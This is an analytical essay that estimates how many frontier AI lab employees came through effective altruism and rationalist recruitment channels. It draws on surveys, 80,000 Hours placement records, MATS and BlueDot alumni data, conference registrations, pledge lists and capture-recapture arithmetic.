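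Overall, 60% of respondents, or about 197 people, named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This appears to be the survey that 80,000 Hours cites when it credits field-building with the growth of AI safety. The 60% excludes projects that the team didn't fund, so it is too low as a measure of field-building in general. But if the survey worked like the 2020 one, the funder could see who wrote each response. That gave respondents some reason to be generous, although fewer of them than one might expect named the funder itself.

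The table also shows that much of the influence came from reading. The six authors in it received 101 mentions in total, more than the university groups did, although one respondent may account for several. Yudkowsky's writing was named by 37 people, about three times as many as named LessWrong, so a count of recruits based on LessWrong accounts would probably miss many of his readers. MATS and the other training programmes look minor partly because they were so new that many respondents had chosen their careers before they could have attended one.

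None of these figures is available for lab employees alone, and Asya does not publish the individual answers. Lab staff may have been more or less likely than other respondents to name a student group. The table also doesn't divide respondents by type of work, so it can't show whether the readers of Yudkowsky who joined labs went into safety teams or into training larger models.

The survey also became outdated quickly because the labs have grown so much. Even if nobody had left since late 2023, about 94% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 and 83% of OpenAI's in July 2026 would have joined after the survey year. A newer survey would also lag, because people in the 2020 survey seemed to take two to four years from hearing about effective altruism to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. Rose thinks most of the influences recorded in the 2020 survey dated from 2015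 to 2018.

### Why 60% of respondents is not 60% of lab staff

For the 2023 survey, the funder sought people who worked on catastrophic risk or might do so. The 60% result therefore can't be read as the share of lab staff, or even of lab safety staff, who came through a field-building programme.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees and the funder surveys the 50 its contacts know. If 30 of them name a programme that the funder supports, the survey result is 60%. If none of the other 950 employees would have named such a programme, the true share is 3%. If one in ten of them would have, that adds 95 people, and the true share is 12.5%. The survey result is 60% in both cases because the funder didn't survey the other 950.

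The high response rate doesn't correct for the selection that matters here, which happened earlier, when the advisers listed people to invite. About 90% of those invited in 2020 replied, which is excellent for a three-hour form, and Open Philanthropy noticed only that people at the edges of its network may have replied a little less often.

The 60% figure is unreliable even for a lab's safety team. Someone who ran a student group is more likely to know the funder's contacts, and so to be invited to the survey, than someone who came to OpenAI's safety work from a computer security job with no interest in effective altruism. Leaving out people with no interest in effective altruism raises the share. Training programmes' surveys of their own alumni have a stronger version of this problem, since every respondent has passed through the programme.

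Rose points out that the 2020 survey mostly collected success stories and captured very little about people who set out towards this kind of work and then turned away. Those people matter for a count of lab recruits. For example, a student might learn about AI risk from a university group, take an engineering job at a lab, and end up working on making models more powerful. A critic would want to count exactly this kind of recruit, but an adviser looking for careers that reduce catastrophic risk would be less likely to put them forward, especially if they had drifted away from old friends in the movement. The field surveys therefore probably overstate recruits as a share of all lab staff and also miss many of the recruits in capabilities roles.

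The conversion used for community surveys doesn't work here because it requires the size of the population that the sample represents. That population is everyone a small circle of advisers would have thought worth recommending, and the only list of them is the one the advisers made.

### What AE Studio's sample shows about who answers

Organisers who recruit differently can get very different samples. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two 2024 questionnaires, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did other work. AE Studio, a technology company that does its own alignment research, found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, and received responses from about 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists.

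The 125 researchers were a large sample for such a small field, since McAleese's totals run to only a few hundred people. Most were under 30, and 18% said they were leading an alignment organisation or helping to lead one. One reader, who had abandoned the form halfway, suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people at small, informal organisations because busy senior researchers would be less inclined to spend time on it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The sample could still lean towards junior people, since a funded researcher two years into the field may be junior by a lab's standards.

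The sample of effective altruists also differed from the EA Survey's. A reader commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that the two surveys' results disagreed. AE Studio attributed most of the difference to its own narrower sample, which included only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. That excluded people still choosing a path or earning to give. Surveys of the same movement can therefore disagree because they define membership differently, and estimates of lab staff based on them would disagree too.

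AE Studio also asked researchers for their opinions on capabilities, but the answers don't show how many of them had capabilities roles. The researchers generally disagreed that alignment research should not go ahead if it might make AI more powerful, although roughly two thirds seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development. Their answers suggest that many people who call themselves alignment researchers would accept work that a critic would classify as capabilities, so asking lab staff to classify their own jobs might undercount capabilities work.

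AE Studio published a list of the employers that its survey respondents were willing to name. The list has about two dozen entries, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google DeepMind. By McAleese's counts, Google DeepMind had enough safety researchers for some to have answered, perhaps without naming their employer. A count based on the list would include no Google DeepMind researchers with ties to these communities, even though Nanda, who found LessWrong as a teenager, was working there.

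## What career advisers and training programmes record

Career advisers and training programmes know whom they have helped, and some ask those people years later where they work. Their records can therefore link a recruitment channel to a job, which the surveys of community members could rarely do. But they collect this information mainly to judge their own work, so they tend to add up placements at all employers and seldom publish separate figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

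### How 80,000 Hours counts a plan change

For several years 80,000 Hours measured its success mainly by counting plan changes, meaning people who altered their careers because of its advice. Its early definition required someone to become at least 20 percentage points more or less confident in a career path, a cause or a next step. 80,000 Hours dropped that rule in 2015 in *New definition of a significant plan change*. The new definition required people to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change the career they intended to pursue, and to believe they would do more good as a result. They also had to name the old path, the new path and what had changed their mind, such as an article or a coaching session. Feeling surer of an existing plan was not enough. A mathematician who moved to economics counted, as did someone who kept their job but gave away an extra 10% of their income.

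Plan changes and recruits overlap only partly. A student who decided to become an AI safety researcher counted as a plan change straight away, even if no lab ever hired them. A researcher who had always meant to work at DeepMind and found the vacancy through 80,000 Hours passes the channel test for a recruit but did not count as a plan change.

According to notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours rated each change a person made at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The rating depended on how likely the person was to have made the change anyway and how much more good they would do because of it, and it could be negative. Examples of changes worth 100 included becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, and taking a job with a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year and planning to donate accordingly. A change worth 10 often meant a roughly 10% chance of reaching such a position, or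 a weaker case that 80,000 Hours had made the difference. About a quarter of the changes worth 1 were people who had pledged to give part of their income to charity. 80,000 Hours then added up the points, so a total of 100 could represent one OpenAI researcher or a hundred people who had pledged donations.

Staff found plan changes through online surveys and by asking the people they had advised. For the highest-rated changes, they also spoke to the person, wrote a case study and usually asked relevant organisations and donors to estimate the value of the change. For example, if someone had moved into AI safety research, staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess that person's potential. Staff lowered the rating if the person didn't follow through. These checks were good at establishing that a career had changed, but staff still relied on the person's own account to judge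 what would have happened otherwise.

Zac Kenton, one of the cases in the 2018 notes, was a doctoral student in theoretical physics in 2016 and expected to stay in academia. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, left his doctorate for a job as a data scientist, and had an advising session. Staff introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the time of the review he was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. He later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher, so a count of lab recruits based on the 2018 notes would not have included him.

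In 2019, 80,000 Hours decided to replace the points with two other measures, one of which was based on long case studies. The staff member who ran the evaluations until late 2022 listed the faults of the case study measure when readers asked about 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. Results arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to prepare. Raters often disagreed with each other and could disagree with their own earlier scores. People questioned by 80,000 Hours staff might also overstate the organisation's influence out of politeness. Outsiders could not check any of this because 80,000 Hours could not share the case studies, which it had last analysed in 2020.

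The other measure, the criteria-based plan change, comes closer to the counterfactual test. It required someone to have taken a different job or course of study, with at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. About 80 of these changes would be counterfactual if the chance was exactly 30% for everyone, and all 266 would be if it was 100%. Even 80 may be a poor guide to how often the advice works, since 80,000 Hours looked for respondents partly among people it already knew it had helped, and team leads sent some of them personal messages.

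### Published placements

The reviews for later years give more figures for actual placements. The figures in the table come from the 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours' (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025, and its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025. They cover all the employers and causes that the service dealt with.

| Figure | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based plan changes | 2022 survey | 266 | new jobs and courses of study |
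| Advising calls | 2024 | 1,317 | calls, whatever happened afterwards |
| Known job board placements | 2024 | 142 | jobs, volunteer projects and grants |
| Known job board placements | first part of 2025 | 40 | the same |
| Further job board placements discovered | second half of 2025 | about 181 | jobs, fellowships, contracts and scholarships |
| Headhunting placements | 2023 to mid-2025 | 24 | hires that the search helped to bring about |

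In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours published an image breaking down job board placements from 2018 to 2024 by organisation, which is the nearest thing to a count for each lab. The review's text has no separate figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and does not sort the placements into capabilities, safety and other roles.

Anthropic added about 640 employees in 2024. If all 142 people known to have been placed that year had gone there, they would have made up 22% of the increase. Their actual share must be far lower, because the job board also listed jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. However, 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times the number it knows about, so 22% is not a firm upper limit.

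80,000 Hours found the 181 placements by surveying 91 organisations. Only 45 gave usable answers, and at those, people from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for a lab, because 80,000 Hours does not name the 45 organisations in the update, and a nonprofit with ten staff that advertises mainly on the board would have a much higher share than a company with thousands of applicants from many sources.

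80,000 Hours has a stricter standard of evidence for its headhunting service, in which staff draw up lists of candidates for hiring managers. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learnt of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference. In the 15 cases it reported for the first part of 2025, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is unusually good evidence that the employer would otherwise have missed the candidate. However, the candidate might still have joined a frontier lab by applying to a different one.

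In an August 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database. So even employers who ask an organisation with roots in effective altruism for candidates hire many people from elsewhere.

Individual stories show some of the roles people took. The plan changes that 80,000 Hours published between 2023 and mid-2025 include those of Nanda and Ethan Perez, who joined Anthropic as a safety researcher. Both did safety work, but 80,000 Hours chose the stories to inspire others and would probably not have featured a reader who went on to train larger models.

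### The dispute over lab jobs on the job board

The job board is the most direct link between 80,000 Hours and lab vacancies, and the kinds of lab jobs on it have changed. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, emailed 80,000 Hours staff to complain that some of the lab jobs on the board had little to do with safety. The staff removed one, a software engineering job on a human data team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the advertisement they first saw. Nine months later Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained that the board still listed similar jobs, with titles such as prompt engineer, IT support and senior software engineer.

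Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. The organisation's career review from the previous year, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, had recommended lab work as one of the best ways to gain skills and contacts in AI, while warning that some jobs could do substantial harm. Hilton's reply is strong evidence that, until at least early 2024, 80,000 Hours knowingly directed some of its readers to lab jobs outside safety. He did not estimate how many of them took one.

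The argument changed in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI lost the leaders of its Superalignment team and the public learnt that it had threatened to take back equity from departing employees who criticised it. On July 3 Raemon (2024), a forum user, asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing the company's jobs altogether, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan might do some good at OpenAI, but thought it wrong for a job board to send people there who might know little about the company.

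The job board's manager replied in the comments on Raemon's post that they had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but did not regard a listing as an endorsement. Since the news broke, 80,000 Hours had listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, a small part of what the company advertised, whereas it had previously included jobs with a looser connection to safety. The manager was happy to list jobs on the Alignment Science and Preparedness teams, but considered those on the Safety Systems team case by case because that team's work was more likely to blend into product development. 80,000 Hours also reworded the notes that accompany lab listings to look less like recommendations of the company.

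A commenter called Elizabeth argued that OpenAI was so well known that nobody qualified for its safety jobs could need 80,000 Hours to tell them the jobs existed. Security specialists were a possible exception, since they might not think of applying to an AI company. If Elizabeth was right, *p*, the chance that a recruit would have reached a frontier lab anyway, was close to 1 for most safety researchers who found OpenAI through the job board. According to another comment, a listing could lower *p* if someone who knew about the job but was hesitating took the listing as a sign of approval and applied.

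The critics got part of what they wanted in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours published a revised version of its advice, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* Events over the previous year had made it more worried about such jobs. It still thought that a lab job was the most valuable option for some readers, but warned that some of the jobs might be "extremely harmful" and told readers to be willing to leave. It repeated the warning about accidental harm in 2025, when it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

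The job board has moved further towards AI. 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In late August 2026 it listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, and a label on each company limited the listings to safety, policy and security roles. OpenAI still had an entry.

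These changes affect what a placement figure means. A lab placement from 2023 could be in IT support or product engineering, while one from 2026 should at least have started in safety, policy or security. The share of placements at AI employers will probably rise after the 2026 change, even if the board sends them no more people than before.

Advising records have a different timing problem, because they can include people who joined a lab before seeking advice. On its recent page *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours asks visitors whether they already work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. An Anthropic engineer who booked a call after reading that page would appear in a list of advisees who work at labs. Counting recruits from such a list would require the date of first contact as well as the date of hiring.

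### MATS alumni in safety and capabilities jobs

MATS, a mentoring programme, surveyed its alumni in early to mid-2024 and counted safety work separately from capabilities work. The survey covered its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". The rest were doing something else, such as academic research on other subjects.

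MATS also described two people who gave the same answer in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Of the three people in total, one worked on the pretraining team at Anthropic and another on "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and a job on it is clearly a capabilities role. The third person worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. MATS originally listed five people but removed two who had not completed the programme in the period it was studying.

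The ratio of safety to capabilities workers depends heavily on whether it includes the late answers and the independent researchers. The table uses headcounts calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and internships, original answers | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| The same, plus independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
| Jobs and internships, plus the two late answers | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
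| All of these | 56 | 3 | 19 to 1 |

The lower two rows slightly overstate the share who went into capabilities work, because they include late answers, which MATS published only for people who had chosen it.

In a 2026 online discussion about field-building, a commenter gave a far lower ratio, writing that long-term career data on MATS alumni showed 8 employed in safety roles for every 1 in a capabilities role. The commenter called them "our alumni" and so presumably works at MATS, but nothing else in the comment confirms this, and the comment gave no counts, dates or method. At 8 to 1, capabilities roles would make up 11% of jobs in the two categories, compared with 3% in the original survey answers.

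Non-response alone could explain the difference. About 85 alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. If half of them worked in safety or capabilities, as among those who answered, and about eight worked on capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs for all 157 alumni would fall to roughly 8 to 1. About 9% of non-respondents would then have capabilities jobs, compared with 1.4% of respondents. Such a gap is plausible, since someone who has left safety research for a pretraining team may be reluctant to tell their old programme.

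The timing of a survey probably matters as well. Some of the alumni surveyed in 2024 had finished the programme less than a year earlier, and many were still doing independent research on short-term grants. Long-term data would include their later jobs. One respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join an alignment team at Anthropic, hoping, among other things, to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab. If that person later moved to a capabilities team, the survey would not record it.

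The two figures may also describe different people. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said it had trained 446 people, almost three times the number in the four programmes it surveyed. The later groups looked for work when the labs were hiring much faster. The definitions may differ too. Survey respondents classified their own jobs, whereas staff who compile career data from public profiles have to decide how to classify "alignment and pretraining".

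MATS wrote in the same call that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but did not give the share working on capabilities. If the 80% applies to all 446 alumni and the ratio is 8 to 1, around 360 work in safety or security and 45 in capabilities. Those 45 would be spread across all AI companies, not only the three frontier labs, and some may have changed jobs since. The survey found one respondent in capabilities, which is consistent with several dozen among all alumni.

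The MATS survey is better evidence of a recruitment channel than most. Since the programme, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Alumni credited the programme with improving their skills or giving them something to show employers, while 8% said it had not contributed to their progress. Mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so some trainees work for months with people who could later recommend them.

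The survey is weaker evidence of what people would have done otherwise. MATS asked alumni to judge its influence, and those who found it most useful had the most reason to answer. The replies also mix two effects, changing what people do and getting them to do it sooner. The founder of one research organisation thought its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later. A programme that only speeds people up raises the number of its alumni at a lab this year, but not the number who will ever work at one.

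### The 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses on AI safety, looked up everyone it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, using LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and added results from a January 2024 survey. Unlike MATS, it did not depend on alumni to reply. Of the 342 people, 18 (5%) had worked on AI safety when they were accepted. By 2024, about 123 (36%) were working on it more or less full-time.

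The increase was 105 people. Eighty-five of them had already written in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety, and the organisers thought the course had only helped them find suitable work sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and the organisers believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By that estimate, fewer than one in five of the 105 entered AI safety because of the course.

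Applying that proportion to the labs would be risky. The organisers searched for work motivated by AI safety, wherever people did it, and did not publish a list of employers. They did not report how many alumni had taken capabilities jobs, and a former student who went straight into ordinary engineering at OpenAI would be among the 219 people not working on safety. There was also no comparison group. The field was growing quickly, and some of the 20 might have entered it through a friend or a later course, while some of the 85 might have given up without this one.

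### People on more than one list

Adding the alumni of all these programmes together would count some people more than once, because they pass through several programmes. 80,000 Hours counts a place on MATS as a job board placement. Someone who finds MATS on the board and later joins Anthropic would therefore count as a placement for 80,000 Hours and as a successful alumnus for MATS. One MATS alumnus mentioned learning machine learning skills at ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety work, so ARENA could count that person too.

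Programmes also send people to one another at an earlier stage. Of the 22 people in the 2018 notes with plan changes worth 10 points, eight had first heard of 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community. A student group or a conference could reasonably count some of those eight as well.

Even if each organisation counts only its counterfactual recruits, the total can be wrong, as 80,000 Hours explained in 2018 with an invented example. Two groups help Sally change career, one for 49 hours and the other for one. If she needed both, each can truthfully claim the whole change, and their claims add up to two careers. If either group's help would have been enough, neither made a counterfactual difference, and the claims add up to zero. Wu's path to OpenAI raised the same difficulty.

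Counting people is simpler than counting claims, but it requires names. Suppose MATS knows of 40 alumni at a lab and 80,000 Hours knows of 30 people there whom it placed or advised (both numbers are invented). The two lists contain 70 different people if nobody is on both, but only 40 if all 30 are also MATS alumni. Without comparing names, an outsider can be sure only that the total is at least 40.

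By comparing names, the two organisations could also estimate how many recruits they had both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If lists of 40 and 30 people had 20 names in common, the estimate for the whole lab would be 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60 recruits, ten more than the lists contain between them. The true number would probably be higher, because the method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other, and a MATS trainee is much more likely than a stranger to have spoken to an 80,000 Hours adviser.

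## What membership lists, event registrations and pledges show

Career advisers and training programmes mostly keep their files private, but some of the effective altruism movement's own lists are public, and people who attend its conferences can usually read others. Counting by list means taking one of these, finding out where each person on it works, and adding up the people at each lab. If every match is right, the total is a lower bound on the number of staff with a tie to the movement, because many sympathisers never join anything. The total bears only on the identity test, and doesn't show how anyone got their job or even whether they joined the movement before the lab. All these counts miss LessWrong readers who avoid effective altruist groups and events.

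### LinkedIn groups and workplace groups

In March 2022 High Impact Professionals, which helps people with ordinary careers do more good, published *Companies with the most EAs and those with the biggest potential*, a study of where to start workplace groups. Its researchers counted the members of several effective altruism groups on LinkedIn by employer, treating each member as an effective altruist, and charted the 30 organisations with the most. Neither the text of the post nor the comments mention OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

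Ranking companies by number of effective altruists favours large employers. A hypothetical company with 80 staff, 15 of them effective altruists, would rank below one with 100,000 staff and 40 effective altruists, though the smaller company's percentage would be hundreds of times higher. One reader asked for each company's total staff and percentage of effective altruists. The tally is also too old to describe the labs now, since at least 98% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 joined after it was made.

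High Impact Professionals warned that its counts could be too high, since someone can join a LinkedIn group without calling themselves an effective altruist. The counts could also be too low. Some workplace groups had reported their actual size to the organization, and a few were two to three times larger than the LinkedIn count, while others matched it. A count of 20 at a lab could therefore mean 20 people or 60. A reader whose company the method had missed suggested that the next EA Survey ask people where they worked.

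High Impact Professionals also kept a directory of workplace groups. *Sharing Our Archived Workplace & Professionals Groups Overview* (Friedrich and High Impact Professionals, 2025) lists 14 employers with a group, including Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not among them, though Google DeepMind staff may belong to the Alphabet group. According to High Impact Professionals' *New resource EA Workplace and Professional Group Directory*, the directory included only groups whose organisers had agreed to a listing, so the labs' absence is weak evidence that they had no groups.

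A company can also employ many effective altruists without having a group for them. One Anthropic employee wrote that they identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did. Their comment was on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a forum post that criticised Daniela Amodei's remarks to *Wired* about the movement. They thought Anthropic was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations.

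### The San Francisco conference of February 2026

The most useful published count for comparing the labs is in Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined.

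Transformer does not name the conference or explain how it counted. The place and month fit the San Francisco edition of *EA Global*, the movement's main conference series, held that year from February 13 to 15. Organisers usually give participants a spreadsheet of attendees, according to *Opinionated Swapcard tips*, a guide to the conference app. Attendees enter their own job title and company, and the guide advises them to enter something meaningful even if it doesn't quite fit their situation. If Transformer's figure came from such a spreadsheet, it could include a contractor who entered "Anthropic" and miss an employee who entered something else.

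Anthropic probably had between 2,400 and 2,900 employees in mid-February. The lower figure comes from assuming steady growth from the end of 2024 to The Information's total for May 2026, and the higher one uses the S-1's total for September instead. Nearly 30 people would be 1.0% to 1.2% of the staff, or about 1% without the recruiters, who may have gone only to find candidates. The recruiters' presence suggests that Anthropic regarded the conference as a place to hire, but doesn't show how many people it hired as a result.

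The other four companies together had fewer than 15 people on the list. Even if all of them worked at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees in March, they would have been about 0.3% of its staff. Anthropic's rate was therefore at least three times OpenAI's. This comparison is more reliable than the 1% figure, because any general fault in the list should affect both companies. A similar comparison would be less fair to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. EA Global planned a London conference for May and let people use one application for all its 2026 events, so DeepMind staff had a good reason to wait for the London one.

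Most registrants probably had some tie to effective altruism, because the conference was for people interested in the movement and organisers had to approve applicants before they could register. Effective altruists who did not register are a bigger problem for the count. If one in five effective altruists at Anthropic registered, there were about 150 of them, or 5% to 6% of the staff. If only one in twenty did, there were about 600, or 21% to 25%. Both rates are hypothetical, and the registration list gives no basis for choosing between them.

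### The Giving What We Can pledge

Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord co-founded, asks people to pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. In November 2026, its *A powerful community of effective givers* listed 11,476 lifetime members in order of joining, with the month each one signed. Another 1,819 people had taken a trial pledge, which lasts for a set period and can be as little as 1% of income.

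Transformer names three signatories at Anthropic whose pledges are public: Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, and Amanda Askell, an early employee. The article adds that "dozens, if not hundreds" of other employees have almost certainly signed too, but this is the reporter's inference and no count supports it. Two hundred signatories is possible, since that would have been about 7% or 8% of Anthropic's staff at the time and less than 2% of everyone on the list, but thirty is just as plausible.

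Finding lab staff on the pledge list would be laborious because it shows names but not employers. Giving What We Can promises members in *Why are the names of pledged members made public* that it will not display contact details or private information. Someone would have to match the names against a separate list of lab staff. The 11,476 pledgers and Anthropic's 5,300 employees make about 61 million possible pairs. If one pair in a million shared a full name by chance, the match would produce about 61 false signatories. The number of matches is a lower bound on the number of staff who have pledged only if someone has checked each match against another detail. The EA Forum's *People directory* can help with this, since it shows people's roles and organisations. One entry, for a data scientist at the research organisation Epoch, also shows that he has been a pledge member since 2017.

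The list also leaves out some people and obscures the identities of others. Giving What We Can's *Our Community* explains that members can resign or ask the organisation to delete their data, and that some appear under initials, a pseudonym or no name at all, for example because they work in a sensitive occupation. Lab employees have had more reason to ask for deletion or anonymity since the Trump administration's attacks on the movement.

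Unlike the other records, the pledge list dates each person's tie to the movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists Amodei as the 43rd signatory and Askell as the 67th. Wikipedia's *Giving What We Can* puts the membership at 31 by the end of 2009 and 67 by the end of 2010, so both probably signed in 2010, more than ten years before Anthropic existed. Someone who signed before joining a lab could have come to it through the movement, but a pledge signed after the job began isn't evidence of that. Even an early pledge doesn't establish that someone was recruited through the movement. Amodei, for example, helped found Anthropic, so nobody recruited him to it.

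### Estimating how many people are on neither list

The conference count was hard to interpret because the share of members who had registered was unknown. A second list can provide an estimate of that share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people at a lab have signed the pledge, 30 registered for a conference, and 12 did both. The two lists then contain 78 different people.

Of the 60 pledgers, 12 registered, which is one in five. If the lab's other community members were equally likely to register, the 30 registrants are a fifth of all the members at the lab, and the total is 150. The general rule is the one that biologists use for fish:

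people on list one × people on list two ÷ people on both = 60 × 30 ÷ 12 = 150

By this estimate, 72 members are on neither list. Because only 12 people are on both lists, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for total membership runs from about 110 to 240.

But pledgers are probably keener than other members to attend a conference. Suppose they are *m* times as likely to register. One in five pledgers registered, so one in 5*m* of the other members did. The 18 registrants who had not signed the pledge therefore represent 18 × 5*m*, or 90*m*, members. Adding the 60 pledgers gives a total of 60 + 90*m*.

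| Pledgers' chance of registering, compared with other members' | Estimated members at the lab |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 105 |
| The same | 150 |
| Twice as high | 240 |
| Three times as high | 330 |
| Five times as high | 510 |

Epidemiologists know the problem of linked lists well because they use the method to count people missing from official records. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* (2022) states that the estimate is too low when people on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high when they are less likely. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2023) describes a case similar to the invented lab. Hospital doctors in France supply the diagnoses for a national database and are often responsible for reporting the same cases to disease registers, so a patient in one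 is likely to be in the other.

This bias can arise even if signing the pledge doesn't cause anyone to register for a conference. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) points out that it is enough for some people to be more likely than others to appear on both lists. It also notes that the bias disappears if people's chances of appearing differ for only one of the lists. The pledge would therefore work well alongside a list on which keen and lukewarm members were equally likely to appear. A conference registration list falls far short of that condition. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff would meet it, but a lab that ran one could work out the answer without the pledge.

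Researchers can't determine *m* from two lists alone. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* states that they need a third source to test whether two lists are independent. For a lab, LinkedIn groups could be that source. A researcher could check whether pledgers in those groups were more likely to register for the conference than other group members, and use the difference to correct the total. The Afghan study had three samples, which allowed a choice among eight statistical models that differed in which pairs of samples they treated as linked. Even three lists would give too low a number if they all mainly attracted the most committed people.

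Missed matches have the opposite effect. If three of the 12 people on both lists used a nickname on one of them, such as Liz for Elizabeth, and the researcher failed to match them, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise from 150 to 200. The lists must also cover the same staff. Someone who signed the pledge, worked at the lab until 2024 and then left could not have registered as its employee in 2026, so leaving such people on the first list would also inflate the estimate.

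An estimate like the 150 covers only people who might plausibly sign a pledge and go to a conference. It leaves out an engineer who applied to Anthropic after reading *The Precipice* and has had no other contact with the movement. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 how many people are there in the EA community* used similar arithmetic for the whole movement, and its estimate has the same limit. It estimated that the 2019 EA Survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists, and since 926 of them had answered, it put their total at 2,315. It limited this estimate to highly engaged people because the evidence behind the 40% mostly concerned them.

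## What hiring accounts and press reports show

Interviews, company histories and first-hand accounts sometimes show whether joining the movement led someone to join a lab, while a pledge list can show only that they joined the movement first. These accounts cover few people, mostly senior or well known, and their staff estimates are usually just a word such as "many" or "most". Founders can pass the influence and identity tests at their own labs but not the channel test, since nobody recruited them.

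### DeepMind's founders and Neel Nanda's list

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and had a LessWrong account. In a 2011 interview posted on the site, he called AI his number one risk for the century. In August 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. They used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries about AI, also invested. These ties help explain how DeepMind got its funding, but they are not evidence of how many of its later employees came through the same communities.

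DeepMind is about as old as effective altruism, so whether Legg counts depends partly on the cut-off date. In one forum argument, a participant said that effective altruists should not be held responsible for DeepMind because Legg's influences predated their movement. Another replied that people in the movement claim credit for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, and should be consistent. A count that includes rationalists avoids the problem because Legg was reading Yudkowsky.

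The fullest account of a route into these labs is Nanda's, which Asya published in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Besides the fan fiction, the 80,000 Hours call and the internships, he lists ESPR, a summer programme on rationality that he attended at 17 or 18, and the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to through these earlier channels, but had lacked the initiative to contact them until the call. The pandemic also contributed by putting him off a master's degree, which left him free for a year of internships.

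Nanda thinks his DeepMind internship did little good in itself but persuaded him that safety research was a real career. At Anthropic he had an excellent mentor in Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and he thinks that after that he was more or less certain to stay in the field. At least four channels could be credited with recruiting him to Anthropic. By the time Google DeepMind hired him as a researcher, he had enough experience not to need any of them.

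Nanda has since become a recruitment channel himself. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' podcast, reports that Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by the age of 26, and that seven of them (14%) worked at major AI companies. This is one of the few figures in these accounts. Wiblin does not give the seven's jobs, and some may be at companies other than the three labs. Nanda takes trainees through MATS, so that programme's figures probably also include some of the seven.

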